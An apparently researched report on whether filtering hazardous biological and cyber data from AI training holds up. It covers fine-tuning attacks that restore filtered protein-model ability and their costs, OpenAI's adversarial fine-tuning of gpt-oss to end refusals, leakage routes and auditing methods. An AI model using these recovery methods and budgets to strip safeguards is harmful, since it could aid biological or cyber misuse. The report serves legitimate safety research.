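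At the same prices, pretraining costs about $19,000, not counting staff, failed runs or computing for tests. Anyone with the viral sequences and the skill could train an unfiltered model of this size for that sum, so filtering one published model can't make the capability cost more than that.

The $79 figure is also for the group of proteins that was slowest to recover, those from bacteriophages and unclassified viruses. At 650 million parameters, that group needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs to recover. Proteins from listed pathogens needed 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, and those from influenza A and other human-infecting viruses had already recovered by the first test, at 0.6 exaFLOPs or less. Removing the protection therefore cost less than $79 for the viruses that the filter is meant to cover.

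Recovery was thorough but not perfect. In a second set of 45 experiments on viral mutations, each recovered model's correlation fell more than 0.05 below its twin's in at most two experiments, and the largest shortfall was 0.136. After the largest recovered model and its twin were trained further on laboratory results for viral and non-viral proteins, their average scores on new viral experiments differed by at most 0.001. Fine-tuning on viruses made the models slightly worse at other proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker.

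The largest filtered model recovered some of its ability when the researchers fine-tuned it on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the twin, although the figure was only 33% on a separate set of experiments. The twin also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. O'Brien and colleagues had seen no such recovery when they fine-tuned their filtered text models on harmless encyclopedia articles. The difference makes sense because ranking mutations is partly a general skill, whereas most of the questions about biological threats required specific facts.

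The length of the attacks may explain much of why text filtering looks far more durable than protein filtering. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the model's training data. The attack on the largest protein model needed between 0.25% and 0.42%. If the text model needed the same share, which is only a guess, an attacker would have to fine-tune it on roughly 1.4 to 2.3 billion tokens. This would still cost only a few hundred dollars in computing, but finding that much suitable text could be difficult.

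Maiwald and colleagues tested only one kind of fine-tuning, in which every parameter could change, and they think attacks that need less compute may exist. They also tested only one model design. Some newer protein models look up related sequences as they run, so a user might be able to supply viral proteins then, without retraining the model.

### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Maiwald and colleagues report that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for medical text. The figures below are for the slowest group of proteins, with the paper's compute figures converted to tokens.

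| Parameters | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | At most 0.13 billion | At most 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.26 to 0.39 billion | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 650 million | 0.92 to 1.05 billion | 0.29% to 0.33% |
| 3 billion | 0.79 to 1.31 billion | 0.25% to 0.42% |

The share clearly rises up to 650 million parameters. Beyond that size the ranges overlap, so the largest model may have needed more tokens than the next-largest or slightly fewer.

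The disagreement with Rathi and Radford may come mostly from how each team scaled its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the protein models grew 4.3-fold and the tokens needed for recovery grew between 2.3-fold and 4-fold. If the pretraining data had also grown 4.3-fold, and recovery had still taken the same number of tokens at each size, recovery as a share of pretraining would have fallen, as it did for medical text. But recovery would probably have taken more tokens, since longer training widens the gap that an attacker has to close. The two studies also differ in subject and in how the models learn, so neither trend can be safely applied to another kind of model.

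An attacker's cost depends on the total compute needed for recovery rather than its share of pretraining compute. That total rose with model size, from at most 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters to at least 14 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think it could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept growing at the same rate up to 40 billion parameters, the size of the larger Evo 2, recovery would cost roughly $900 to $3,600. This is a long extrapolation from small protein models, and Evo 2 has a different design and processes DNA. But it suggests that compute would be a substantial obstacle only for models larger than any discussed here.

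### When the missing data is public

O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining suitable training text to be the main obstacle for someone attacking a filtered language model. Protein and genome models have little of this protection because their developers mostly train on public databases and exclude some of the sequences. An attacker can use the same simple exclusion rule to select the missing sequences, without needing an expert to read them. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most of the relevant sequences are public, though they warn that this may not hold for other kinds of data.

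The remaining obstacle to undoing a filter is skill. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes data filtering as a way to slow or deter misuse of open-weight biological models without blocking it, and argues that language models can help people remove such safeguards. If its argument is right, the skill needed to undo a filter is falling even when the filter stays the same. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, fine-tuning code and sorted viral data because they feared helping an attacker.

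### Controlling access to pathogen data

If filtering fails because the excluded data is public, one remedy is to keep the most sensitive data from becoming public. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues have developed a scheme with five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | Data covered | Access |
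|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs of use |
| 2 | Data on how viruses with pandemic potential in animals spread between species or escape detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with those traits enhanced | Screening in advance |

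At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they can run programs on the data but take out only results that have been checked. Health researchers in England, Wales and the United States already use such systems for patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar anyone from exporting the raw weights of models trained there on highly hazardous data, so those models could never be released as open-weight models.

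They argue that the scheme could make other open releases safer, because a developer has less reason to worry about publishing a filtered model if attackers can't get the data they need for fine-tuning. Laboratory measurements of what mutations do are expensive and take expertise to produce, so they would be harder to replace than computing power.

The ESM-2 study offers some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only certain viral families, performance fell mainly on those families and little on the rest. So the models relied on data from a family to perform well on it, rather than simply generalising from other viruses. However, the two papers are not fully independent, because Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on both.

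The scheme would cover only newly created data, so it could limit what future models learn about viruses but wouldn't stop people from undoing today's filters. The ESM-2 study used a 2021 version of a public database, which would stay available and contains every sequence needed to undo them.

The scheme also assumes that sequences alone reveal too little about how a virus behaves, which nobody has properly tested. Bloomfield and colleagues place the strictest controls on measurements of function for this reason. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the control levels would need revision if models can generalise well from such data. ESM-2's weak performance on viruses is consistent with their view, but other designs do better. The partial recovery after fine-tuning on non-viral experiments is evidence against the scheme, which would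 leave those measurements open.

Scientists also have practical objections. Access committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and researchers have complained of arbitrary decisions that are nearly impossible to appeal. In response, Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines, independent appeals and clear rules from a new Pathogen Data Board. They would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most. Secure systems with enough computing power to train AI models would be expensive, and the group wants Congress to pay for building them.

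Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts something similar, because a dataset published in one country is available in all of them. Some of the proposed technical controls are also immature. For example, hidden marks that trace a leaked dataset to its source may not survive editing.

Closed data would also make filtering claims harder to check. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily evaluate what a model might gain from proprietary or state-controlled datasets. Maiwald and colleagues could train matching unfiltered models and measure the resources needed for recovery because the viral sequences were public. Under strict access rules, only approved researchers could repeat that experiment with the most sensitive data, and everyone else would have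 to trust their results.

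## OpenAI's gpt-oss and other open releases: what was documented and what was tested

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but not their training data. OpenAI had filtered CBRN material out of the pretraining data but gave few details about how. It reported far more about a test it ran before the release, in which its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then measured how dangerous it had become.

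### What OpenAI disclosed about the filter

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers filtering in two short passages. In the first, OpenAI writes that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. In the second, it repeats that it removed some harmful CBRN data during pretraining. OpenAI trained the models on trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science and programming, so the filters had a lot of relevant text to screen.

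OpenAI doesn't explain how the filters work, where it set the threshold or how much text it removed. The filters might have resembled the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, which flagged 8% of documents, or they might have caught only a few of the most alarming pages. It is also unclear whether OpenAI adjusted the filters for an open release. GPT-4o is a closed model, so OpenAI could supplement its filters by monitoring use and banning accounts.

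The model card contains no comparison with an unfiltered twin. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for the same type of processor, a twin would have cost

2,100,000 × $4 = $8.4 million.

The smaller model took almost ten times less computing to train, so its twin would have cost a little under $1 million. That is a lot for a university but not for OpenAI, which assumed in its safety tests that an attacker might spend seven figures on computing.

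### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that determined attackers will modify the model before using it. So they tried to estimate the worst outcome by raising gpt-oss-120b's abilities in biology and cybersecurity as far as OpenAI's own training methods allowed.

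The researchers assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, has good training infrastructure and can collect relevant data, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology, giving it a web browser to use. The model could also browse during the tests, but they blocked websites that might contain the answers.

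OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability is meaningful help to novices that enables them to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues used four written tests, rather than laboratory trials with novices, and compared the scores with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the other three, so the researchers placed it below High as well. This reasoning depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly. o3 may not have been far below the threshold, since OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as High the month before.

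Comparisons with human experts give a more mixed picture. The table combines results from the model card and the study.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
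| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

After the attack, a model trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge could outscore experts on written questions about biological threats. The browser may have supplied some of what the filter had removed. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to browsing and the end of refusals. Allowing a browser makes the test a more realistic estimate of risk, because real attackers have browsers too, but it also makes it impossible to tell how much the model knew by itself, which is what a filter is supposed to change.

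To see how much the release would add to what people could already download, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but often by a small margin, and it had a clear lead only on the unpublished protocols. Without fine-tuning or a browser, gpt-oss performed at or near the level of at least one of the other models on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what open-weight models could do.

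In this comparison, the researchers tested gpt-oss more strictly than the other open-weight models. They did not fine-tune the others or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated how exceptional gpt-oss was.

### Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues disclose that OpenAI, besides applying the CBRN filters, cut several biology datasets roughly in half, a step the model card omits. OpenAI had not made this cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests. The researchers used the same training to stop both models from refusing, then compared them on biology. They expected o4-mini to do better, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

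O'Brien and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this one if both count as tests of filtering, but the OpenAI comparison tests something much milder. Half of the biology text remained. As a rough guide, assume that halving the data on a subject raises a model's loss on it as much as halving the computing would, with the exponent of 0.05 used earlier to interpret Rathi and Radford's slowdowns. The loss would then rise by a factor of

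2^0.05 ≈ 1.035,

or about 3.5%. A few exams could easily miss a change of that size.

The comparison model, o4-mini, also wasn't a matched control for gpt-oss. OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size or training data, and the two models may differ in many ways that affect biology scores. OpenAI may also have applied the same CBRN filters to both, in which case the comparison couldn't have detected the filters' effect, however large.

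Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result may also mean attackers would gain little from quickly giving gpt-oss more biology text. That inference is weak, because adding ordinary biology to a model that has already read a good deal of it is different from supplying specific documents it has never seen. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that restoring the documents removed by the CBRN filters might increase the model's abilities further.

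OpenAI did not test this, although it was better placed than an outsider to identify the documents. Its attack relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the training rewards the good ones. That can sharpen skills and teach a model to use a browser, but it is a slow way to teach facts the model has never encountered. *Deep Ignorance* trained its filtered models directly on text about the subject that had been filtered out. OpenAI's study therefore doesn't show how much training it would take to restore what its filter removed, even though its imagined attacker had a much larger budget than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

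### What the reviewers examined and what carried the decision

Before publication, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the attack: METR, which evaluates AI capabilities; SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft, unpublished details of the data and methods, and an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the highly urgent ones. For example, it added a test whose answers were not available online and clarified its assumptions about less wealthy attackers.

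OpenAI explains why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations. The first was to use stronger software around the model in every test, which OpenAI had tried in part and expected to help little. The second was to stop using the published-protocol test as part of the threshold, because it is an imperfect test of real troubleshooting. The third concerned how to count refusals when comparing open and closed models. None of the recommendations that OpenAI describes is about the pretraining filter.

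SecureBio also ran its own biology tests. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In the model card, OpenAI describes the fine-tuned model as below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to test, so the claim that these newer models had caught up is based on OpenAI's internal tests.

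OpenAI based its release decision mainly on direct tests. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "contributed to" the decision to publish. OpenAI presents filtering as one of its safety measures, but neither of its two main conclusions, about the threshold and about rival models, depends on it. Without the test scores, the filter would have given OpenAI almost no evidence to support release.

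This testing is a better basis for a decision than a sentence about filtering, but it has weaknesses. The researchers list several reasons a real attacker might do better than they did, including the small training sets and simple software tools they used. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because open-weight models can still reach a dangerous level through a series of releases that are each barely more capable than the last. They expected that even small open models might reach the High capability level if progress continued at a similar pace.

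### Filtering claims in 2026

Moonshot AI, an open-weight developer in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and made a more specific claim about filtering, though for cyberattacks. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming. It did not want to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

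Moonshot also published the kind of comparison that is missing for gpt-oss. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The success rate was about a tenth lower with the measures, and the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. The filtered model that Moonshot released was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

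The comparison with rivals is more favourable. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese report on the publication of the weights on 5 November, includes Moonshot's scores. On what seems to be the same internal test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% and GLM-5.3 scored 57.1%. The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten both, with a lead of less than five points over DeepSeek, whereas the released version came second. If the test is sound, the filter kept Moonshot from releasing the highest-scoring model of the three. But press accounts of the release mention no attempt to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning, and preventing such a small lead matters little if an attacker can easily regain it.

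K3.1 Pro's size may offer some protection, because fine-tuning it would require far more equipment than most individuals have. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ITHome estimates that its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. By contrast, the smaller gpt-oss model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Meta's public case for its open-weight releases relies on safety training and tests. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's model card for a smaller release from August 2026, rates chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others can modify the weights, and that the model passed the company's release criteria. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers the model family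 behind both releases, describes evaluations of chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity and loss of control as evidence for the company's launch decision.

The table compares the filtering claims for gpt-oss and K3.1 Pro with the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*. That paper shows how much detail a developer can publish about a filter without revealing the removed text. The last row lists other prominent open-weight models.

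| Model | Claim made | Method given | Amount given | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | CBRN material filtered from pretraining data | GPT-4o's filters; workings not stated | Not stated for the filters; several biology datasets roughly halved | No unfiltered twin; no clear effect of the halving against o4-mini |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber material removed from training data and reinforcement-learning tasks | Not given in press reports | Not given in press reports | 81.0% against 90.5% on an internal test |
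| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | Biological-threat text removed from pretraining and annealing data | Keyword list, with its construction described | 8.42% and 9.36% of documents | 24.4% against 36.3% for the twin on WMDP-Bio, cloze scoring |
| Gemma, Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6, Muse Glimmer | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient by itself, and in autumn 2026 he wrote that he worried companies were treating it as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models become more capable. He also thinks developers of open-weight models have barely begun to invest even in filtering, the simplest method, and have neglected research on anything stronger. He urged them to put significant resources into tamper resistance immediately, for the sake of their own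 future and everyone else's.

One reader, who had seen little from open-weight developers about filtering, asked which companies the worry was about. Another thought the worry was misplaced, since the companies advertising filtering mostly released poor models. A reply gave Moonshot as a counterexample because it had developed a strong model and its filtering made headlines, even though the measured effect looked weak. That seems a fair criticism of the headlines but a little harsh on Moonshot, which did publish the measurement. OpenAI isn't a good example of the worry either, since it tested gpt-oss assuming that attackers would get past its safeguards.

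### How removed knowledge comes back

OpenAI's statement about gpt-oss covers pretraining. A model goes through several more stages before release, and it can learn the filtered-out content during any of them.

Midtraining is the most obvious route, and the figures in *Deep Ignorance* give an idea of the possible scale. The annealing stage covered 50 billion tokens, and the two-stage filter removed 4.96% of its documents. If those documents were of average length, they contained

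0.0496 × 50 billion ≈ 2.5 billion tokens,

about eight times as many as the study's longest fine-tuning attack. Much of that text was probably harmless, given the classifier's low cutoff. Still, a developer who filtered only the pretraining data could put back more hazardous text by accident than O'Brien and colleagues used on purpose.

According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found that cyber material and vulnerability-research tasks had ended up in its midtraining data and reinforcement-learning environments, and removed them from both.

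A model rewarded for breaking into software during reinforcement learning can learn the skill without reading a description of it. A document classifier would have nothing to flag, so the developer has to review the training tasks. After pretraining, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on problems in programming, mathematics, science and other subjects, and its description of the filter does not cover these problems.

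ITHome reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training the existing Kimi K3 further, so the new model could have kept whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining. The two versions that Moonshot compared may well have shared this starting point. If so, the 9.5-point difference between them reflects only the later stages of training. Starting the filter late could explain why the model kept so much of its hacking ability, as in Rathi and Radford's test of a filter switched on partway through training.

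Hazardous knowledge can also enter training data through synthetic text. Developers often have one model write textbooks, explanations or practice questions for another. If the writing model was trained on unfiltered data, it can reproduce hazardous knowledge in new words. A filter can scan this text too, but one designed for journal articles may miss the same facts in a dialogue or a worked exercise.

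In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher. Meta made Muse Glimmer this way from the outputs of Muse Spark, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Filtering the student's web data would not remove hazardous content from the teacher's answers. The developer would have to filter the teacher's training data, its answers, or both. This is difficult when the answers cover many topics, because even an answer to an ordinary biology question can contain hazardous knowledge.

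Distillation might also leave knowledge out, because a teacher model that refuses questions on a subject gives the student little to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. This explanation combines an allegation with a guess, and a model can be weak at hacking for many other reasons.

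Independent tests by CAISI (the US government's centre for testing AI models) and the UK AI Security Institute showed K3's weakness in cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so even if distillation kept some cyber knowledge out of the model, it did not make the model refuse the task.

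A developer can truthfully say it filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data even if the model learned that material in later training. A claim about the finished model therefore has to cover all the data and tasks used after pretraining, and any models that produced them.

### From knowledge to laboratory work

Even removing all hazardous content from the training data would reduce risk only to the extent that missing knowledge prevents harm. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this link between knowledge and harm in a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from language models and recorded how many completed a core sequence of biological tasks. The two groups had similarly little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

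Four of the 77 participants with a language model (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). The models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. This result fits OpenAI's tests, in which gpt-oss did well on written questions but fell short of experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

However, these numbers are small, so the result is very uncertain. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about nine percentage points in favour of working without a model to about six in favour of working with one. The result is therefore consistent with language models nearly doubling the completion rate, from 6.6% to 12.7%. Modest help is hard to measure in a trial where almost everyone fails, but it still matters if enough people try.

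The trial also compared people with and without access to a model, so it doesn't measure the effect of filtering. If unfiltered models gave novices no useful help with laboratory work, filtering the training data would have prevented little harm by novices. That reasoning applies to mid-2025 models and untrained people. Someone who already knows how to handle cells might benefit much more from a missing fact or a good plan, and later models may be better at teaching practical skills.

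*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks to over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices who could use only the ordinary internet. The paper reports a 4.16-fold improvement, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 that it labels as an odds ratio, but the ratio of the two rounded accuracies is about 3.4. On one biology programming task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. Novices with models often came close to expert scores or exceeded them.

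The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, where people without a model scored 0.582 and people with one scored 0.534, a difference that could be due to chance. So the benefit varied even among tasks that required no lab work. A filter that makes a model worse at exam questions could remove much of its value for computer-based design and planning, yet change little for a novice who can't keep cells alive. Neither experiment included a filtered model, and neither was designed to study trained biologists, the people most likely to get past the practical obstacles.

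## Can outsiders check that data was left out?

OpenAI said it had filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but outsiders could only test the model, not look at the data. Whether anyone can check such a claim depends on what the developer publishes and what records it made during training.

### When the data is public

Outsiders can check most easily when a developer publishes everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, releases its OLMo language models with the training data, the code that prepared it and copies of the weights saved during training. Anyone can search the text for a phrase, run a hazard classifier over it, or rerun the filters and compare the output with the published corpus. The institute also publishes data from later training stages, so outsiders can look for filtered material that was reintroduced after pretraining.

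Searching the data only works for people who know what to look for. The number of hits is also a poor measure of danger, because most mentions of a common chemical probably have nothing to do with weapons.

A public corpus does not prove that the developer trained only on that corpus. An outsider would have to repeat the training to confirm this. One *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 processor-hours to train, which would cost about $62,000 at $4 an hour. Even then, the weights would not match exactly unless both runs controlled for small rounding differences between processors.

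O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they filtered out. Others can repeat the comparison between the filtered models and their unfiltered counterpart, but they can't judge whether the filter removed the right documents.

Developers have a good reason to withhold the documents they removed, since a list of them would save an attacker much of the work of preparing adversarial fine-tuning. A more precise filter produces a more useful list, so the developers with the most precise filters have the most reason to keep their removals secret. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 35 million documents, most of them probably harmless, which would make them a poor guide for an attacker. A filter that removed only 10,000 documents, all of them hazardous, would produce a much better one.

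A developer also can't easily keep the removals secret while publishing the rest of the data. If the developer starts from a public collection and publishes the filtered version, anyone can compare the two and see what is missing. The developer could make the hazardous documents harder to pick out by also removing a large random sample of harmless ones, but this would leave less training data. Genome models mostly avoid the problem because the excluded sequences are already in public databases.

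### Membership inference

An outsider with only the weights can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. It relies on a model's tendency to assign slightly higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not.

1. Choose a candidate text, such as a paper that the filter should have removed.
2. Run the model over the text and record the probability it gives to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text x of L tokens, the average log-likelihood is LL(x) = (1/L) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).
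3. Correct for how predictable the text is in general, since any model will give a stock phrase a high probability. One way is to put other passages in front of the text and measure how much LL(x) changes.
4. Compute the same score for similar texts that can't have been in the training data, for example because their authors wrote them later. Set a threshold that only 5% of these exceed.
5. Count the candidate as part of the training data if its score is above the threshold.

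*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) adapts the test to commercial models that return text without probabilities. It estimates each word's probability by asking the model for the next word many times. On a benchmark of 240 short passages, with false alarms held at 5%, the test found an average of 42% of the training passages across three commercial models. The rate ranged from 22% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 67% for GPT-5-Chat. For Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, it was 23%.

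Having the weights makes the test easier to run, because the auditor can read the probabilities directly, but doesn't make it much more accurate. In tests on 32-token passages with four older open-weight models, the simple average log-likelihood identified 14% of training passages at the same false-alarm rate. The best method with direct access to probabilities identified 33%, about the same as Niu and colleagues' sampling method.

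Membership inference attacks test whether a text was in a model's training data. The signal is weak because a large model is trained on most documents only once or a few times among trillions of tokens. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) concluded that most of these tests barely beat random guessing. Tests often score better on benchmarks whose unseen passages are more recent than the seen ones, but they can do so partly by detecting when a text was written.

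The method is also harder to use on filtered subjects. Niu and colleagues place two sets of reference passages before the candidate, one from the training data and one from outside it. Accuracy fell to chance when they swapped three of the seven passages between the sets. It was also close to chance when the passages were correctly labeled but came from a different kind of source, the code-hosting site GitHub. An auditor checking for virology papers would therefore want some virology papers that the model certainly trained on, but if the filter worked, there are few or none. The auditor could use artificial reference passages instead, with some loss of accuracy.

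Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 hazardous papers, 100 of which the filter missed and left in the training data. A test with these error rates, which flags 23% of included papers and 5% of the others, would flag 23 of the 100 and 495 of the remaining 9,900. Fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct, and the auditor would fail to find 77 of the 100 papers left in the data.

The auditor can do better by counting flags across the whole set. If the developer had removed every paper, the test would still flag about 500 by mistake, give or take 44. With 100 papers in the training data, the expected number is 518, well within that range. The auditor could detect the excess only if the data contained about 240 or more of the papers and the auditor knew the false-alarm rate precisely.

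Proving that the data contained no hazardous documents is much harder than finding one. A model that continues a long, distinctive passage word for word almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy, but a model's failure to do so proves little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. Even confirming that a hazardous document was in the data may not contradict the developer, who claimed to have filtered the data, not to have caught every such document.

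### Testing the model instead of its data

Without access to the training data, a third party can still measure what hazardous knowledge the model has and how much fine-tuning it takes to teach it the rest. OpenAI ran similar adversarial tests on gpt-oss before release, and anyone with the weights and suitable data can do the same afterwards. For a release decision, a good measurement of how much fine-tuning is needed is more useful than a confirmed statement about the training data, because it concerns what users can do with the model.

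Fine-tuning a model on harmless text can also provide some evidence about its original training data. It can restore suppressed knowledge, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, but it can't teach the model hazardous facts it never learned. So if a supposedly filtered model starts answering hazardous questions after this fine-tuning, the developer probably suppressed the knowledge after the model had learned it.

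When a model fails questions about a hazardous topic, that is weaker evidence about its training data than correct answers would be. It may have failed for reasons other than filtering, and outsiders seldom have an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data to rule those out. Tests also cover only what the tester thought to ask. A reliable account of the training data would give some information about the topics the tests missed, which is the main reason to want one even when good tests exist.

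### Commitments

A developer that won't publish its data can instead publish a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing it. The developer then can't swap the data later without anyone noticing.

The usual construction is a hash tree. A hash function turns any document into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two documents that give the same string. The developer hashes every document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one string remains. To show later that a document belongs to the collection, it reveals the document and one hash from each level of the tree. With the 410 million documents of *Deep Ignorance*, the number of levels is

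log₂(410,000,000) ≈ 29,

so the proof takes up less than a kilobyte. The developer can prove absence as well if it sorts the hashes first. It then reveals the two neighbouring entries between which the missing document's hash would fall, along with a proof that the list is in order.

However, a published list of plain hashes for the removed documents would let anyone who has a paper check whether the developer considered it hazardous, by computing the paper's hash and looking for it in the list. Mixing a secret random number into each hash prevents this.

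The larger difficulty is that a commitment only shows that the developer had a certain collection at a certain time. The developer could commit to a clean collection and train on another. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to address this, which they called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a verifier a record of the run, including the data in order and copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they looked for a less demanding way to check the record. A model briefly fits the text it has just seen better than other text, so each saved copy of the weights should fit the data just before it in the record unusually well.

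Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that such traces can't rule out additional, undeclared text. A developer could train on hazardous papers as well as everything in the record, and all the expected traces would still be there. The method rarely detected such additions in their comparison, and undeclared additions are the kind of cheating that matters most for a filtering claim.

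### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows a party trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the data.

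To make such a proof, the developer writes the training computation as a very large set of equations, then has to convince the verifier that it knows values satisfying all of them. The verifier sends random challenges that someone without such values would almost certainly fail, and learns nothing from the answers except that the equations hold. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the training method usually does not stay secret, because the proof or the program that checks it has to specify the method. Many companies would consider their training method a trade secret.

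These proofs would be close to ideal if they took less computation. *zkDL* (2023), which its developers called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, takes just under a second for each update of a network with 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives more recent figures for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

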